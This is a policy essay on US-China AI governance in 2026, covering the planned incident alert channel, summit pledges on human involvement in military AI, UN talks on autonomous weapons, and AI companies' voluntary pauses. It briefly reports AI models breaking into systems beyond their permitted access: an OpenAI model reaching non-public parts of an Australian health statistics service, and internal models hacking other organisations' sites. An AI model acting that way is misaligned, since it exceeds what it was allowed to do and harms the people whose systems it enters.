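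The larger gap is that, by mid-November, neither government had explained who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article shows why the reporting threshold matters with a case from June, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and testing. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to report the intrusion if the service had been Chinese. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

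A warning could prevent that mistake, which gives both sides a reason to use the channel. But a government that reports an incident admits that its companies have lost control of a system, and may reveal what the system can do. The government may also not know about the incident until the company chooses to report it. No penalty for silence has been announced, and the other side might never find out about the incident.

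The Soviet Union faced a similar choice after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986. It said nothing in public for more than two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. An AI system that breaks into foreign computers may leave no comparable sign of where it came from.

The incident channel also works only if the other government answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon tried to arrange a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. There will be little evidence that the channel works until one government has used it to report something serious and the other has responded.

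### What Shenzhen produced

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but a week later the governments still had not announced a date for the next round. The official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the round as scheduled for that month. The leaders' conversation may have replaced it.

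That conversation covered AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the same summit, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

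Bessent said, more specifically, that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to all military uses. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", since a commander who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute is still involved. Xinhua reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. If only the United States has described the agreement, China can easily deny it.

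The meeting also didn't stop either government from competing. The American rule on Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres took effect the same day. The rule wasn't a breach, because neither government had promised to relax its technology controls in return for safety talks, but it shows how little of the rivalry these talks cover.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia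 has also resisted binding rules.

So far the governments have promised only to draft a text. It would have to provide any verification or penalties, and both would be hard to design. The same drone may be able to fly with or without a human choosing its targets, depending on its software, so an inspector could learn little from the aircraft about how an army would use it. Drones are already in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where agreements have almost never succeeded.

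The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Chatham House warns that consensus pushes UN agreements on AI towards whatever the least willing member will accept. Governments that wanted a ban on anti-personnel landmines faced the same obstacle in the 1990s. They left the UN talks and negotiated their own treaty in 1997. Most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty greatly reduced the use of landmines for many years. But in 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five European members that border Russia announced they would leave. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons that lacked the major powers would face the same pressure to leave.

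Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027, according to a memo dated 30 November. That is about a year before the experts' deadline. The armed forces may then find a limit harder to accept, because they will have built units and plans around the weapons it would cover.

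### Companies and their pledges

AI companies face the same temptation as states, since one that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. American companies should find an agreement easier to keep than states do, because they share a government that could enforce it. But most of their promises have been voluntary.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 companies' public conduct with eight commitments they made to the Biden administration, starting in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety policies by February 2025, including the conditions under which they would stop developing a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counts the policies that were published. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause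 training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures.

| Pledge | Who could check it | Penalty in the pledge | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Outsiders, from what companies published | None | Companies scored just over half on average |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Anyone, for publication, but mainly the company itself for stopping | None | About 12 of 20 signatories had published policies by March 2025 |
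| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Mainly Anthropic | None | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |

The average in the first row combines very different scores. OpenAI scored 83% overall. On securing models against theft, the 16 companies averaged 17%, and 11 of them scored nothing. Because Wang and colleagues relied on public information, a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored nothing. Publishing the details could help thieves, so companies face a trade-off similar to the one that leads states to refuse inspectors. The security scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check these promises than that companies broke them.

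Under the Seoul commitments, publishing a policy is also much easier than stopping a profitable project. Anthropic's promise to stop lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world might become less safe. A player in a stag hunt reasons the same way when it expects the other to defect. Anthropic may have been right about its competitors, but a company can't reassure its competitors with a promise it will drop when it expects them to race.

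In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Both paused training on new models and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Companies can therefore stop without being compelled to, but these pauses were responses to failures inside the companies themselves, and were short enough that they did little harm to either company's competitive position.

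On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter was not binding. Its signatories wanted verification and coordination that would make restraint less risky for each company.

Anthropic has also called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Companies face a legal obstacle here that states don't, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. A joint slowdown might therefore need government permission even if every company wanted it.

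In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation to supply what the voluntary pledges lacked. Evaluators inside the laboratories would check compliance, and the government could block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

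The plan also shows why companies and states can't solve this problem separately. Dan Wang put the American lead over Chinese models at six to nine months. If each day of waiting shortened that lead by a day, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a fifth and a half of it. The actual loss would be smaller, because companies could continue other research in the meantime. But they would have to wait again for each much stronger model, so Congress would have reason to ask whether Chinese companies were waiting too.

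Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. Anthropic slowed down nine months after giving up its promise to do so. Outsiders can't easily confirm when a training run starts, and Anthropic would face no penalty if it started early.

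The delay may achieve very little by itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. If so, each week of delay postpones them by 8 to 12 hours. We would expect an effect this small if competitors keep going and Anthropic continues its own smaller-scale research. It also matches the five-power example of free-riding on restraint.

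The delay would matter far more if others copied it. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, they might do so if they found the commitment convincing. The other companies gave up almost nothing by publicly endorsing a slowdown. If one of them made a comparable delay without an incident forcing it, that would be the first good evidence that restraint spreads from one company to another.

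### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Chatham House argues that a substantive and lasting system of AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for governments than coordinating. In its view, the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty because it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to models and training methods. International institutions have neither the power nor the expertise to overcome these obstacles, and governments can't even agree on how large the risks are.

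The events of 2026 support much of this. Trump and Xi met three times without agreeing on anything that either could enforce. But both reasons for deadlock have weaknesses. American regulation can't protect Americans from a Chinese system that escapes control, so Washington would gain something from a treaty that it can't get from its own laws. And inspectors who count chips or check coded records of network traffic wouldn't need to see China's models. So agreements to limit computing power might be possible even where agreements on the models themselves are not.

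Competition is no longer holding up talks between the two governments. They began discussing guardrails in May, before the July incidents became public. Those incidents may have sped up the agreement on an alert channel, but no one has shown that they caused it.

Past crises offer mixed evidence. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect others. After Covid-19, which killed millions of people, they took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement. The United States stayed out, and the rest postponed the hardest part, the rules for sharing dangerous germs and the vaccines developed from them. The nuclear convention was probably easier to agree on because reporting an accident requires little of a government, while sharing vaccines in an emergency means that some of its own citizens must wait.

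Governments also still disagree about how the pandemic began. An AI disaster could cause a similar dispute, especially if each side suspected the other of an attack. A crisis therefore seems more likely to produce a better alert system than a limit on development. Waiting for a crisis is also risky. The first serious disaster might be too large to recover from, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals that have raced too far beyond what is safe may no longer find a pause worthwhile.

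The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before the September summit, is more hopeful. The second half of its title is a warning not to rule the two leaders out. Both halves have been right so far, since the leaders didn't slow AI development but did create a dialogue and promise a channel that had not existed in the spring. Optimists and pessimists each expected roughly this, so the record is weak evidence for either side.

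### Whether small steps build trust

Some analysts think modest agreements can lead to larger ones. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability more durable. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that don't reveal sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder them. The consultant George Chen made a similar case for farm trade, telling Ng that easy deals show results and build mutual trust.

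The Cold War gives this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, agreed in 1971 to notify each other of accidents with nuclear weapons, and agreed to the first limits on strategic missiles in 1972. But the hotline followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the same history also fits Chatham House's view. The later agreements might also have come without the hotline.

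A kept promise should create more trust the more tempting it was to break. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing would honour a demanding agreement on AI. Suppose also that a government that would honour such an agreement keeps easy promises 95% of the time, and one that would not keeps them 90% of the time. After Beijing keeps one easy promise, Washington should raise its estimate only from 50% to about 51%. After ten, the estimate should reach 63%. If the promise is instead hard to keep, so that a reliable government keeps it 90% of the time and an unreliable one 30%, a single kept promise should raise the estimate from 50% to 75%. Washington would need to see about 20 easy promises kept to reach the same estimate.

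Almost everything the two governments have agreed on AI so far is an easy promise. They have agreed to talk, to keep humans involved, and to set up a channel whose rules they haven't published. Most of these commitments are also only weeks or months old, so even perfect compliance would be little evidence that they would comply with a cap on training.

Small steps can still be useful even if they don't create trust. Officials who meet regularly know whom to call, and that contact could prevent a misunderstanding between governments that expect the worst of each other. Joint tests of monitoring equipment could show whether a larger agreement is technically possible, as they did for limits on nuclear explosions.

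If the two governments agreed on what they must report through the incident channel, keeping that promise could require a sacrifice. A government that disclosed a serious failure by one of its own companies before the other side could discover it would give up some secrecy and prestige, so one such report would be better evidence of restraint than another summit statement.
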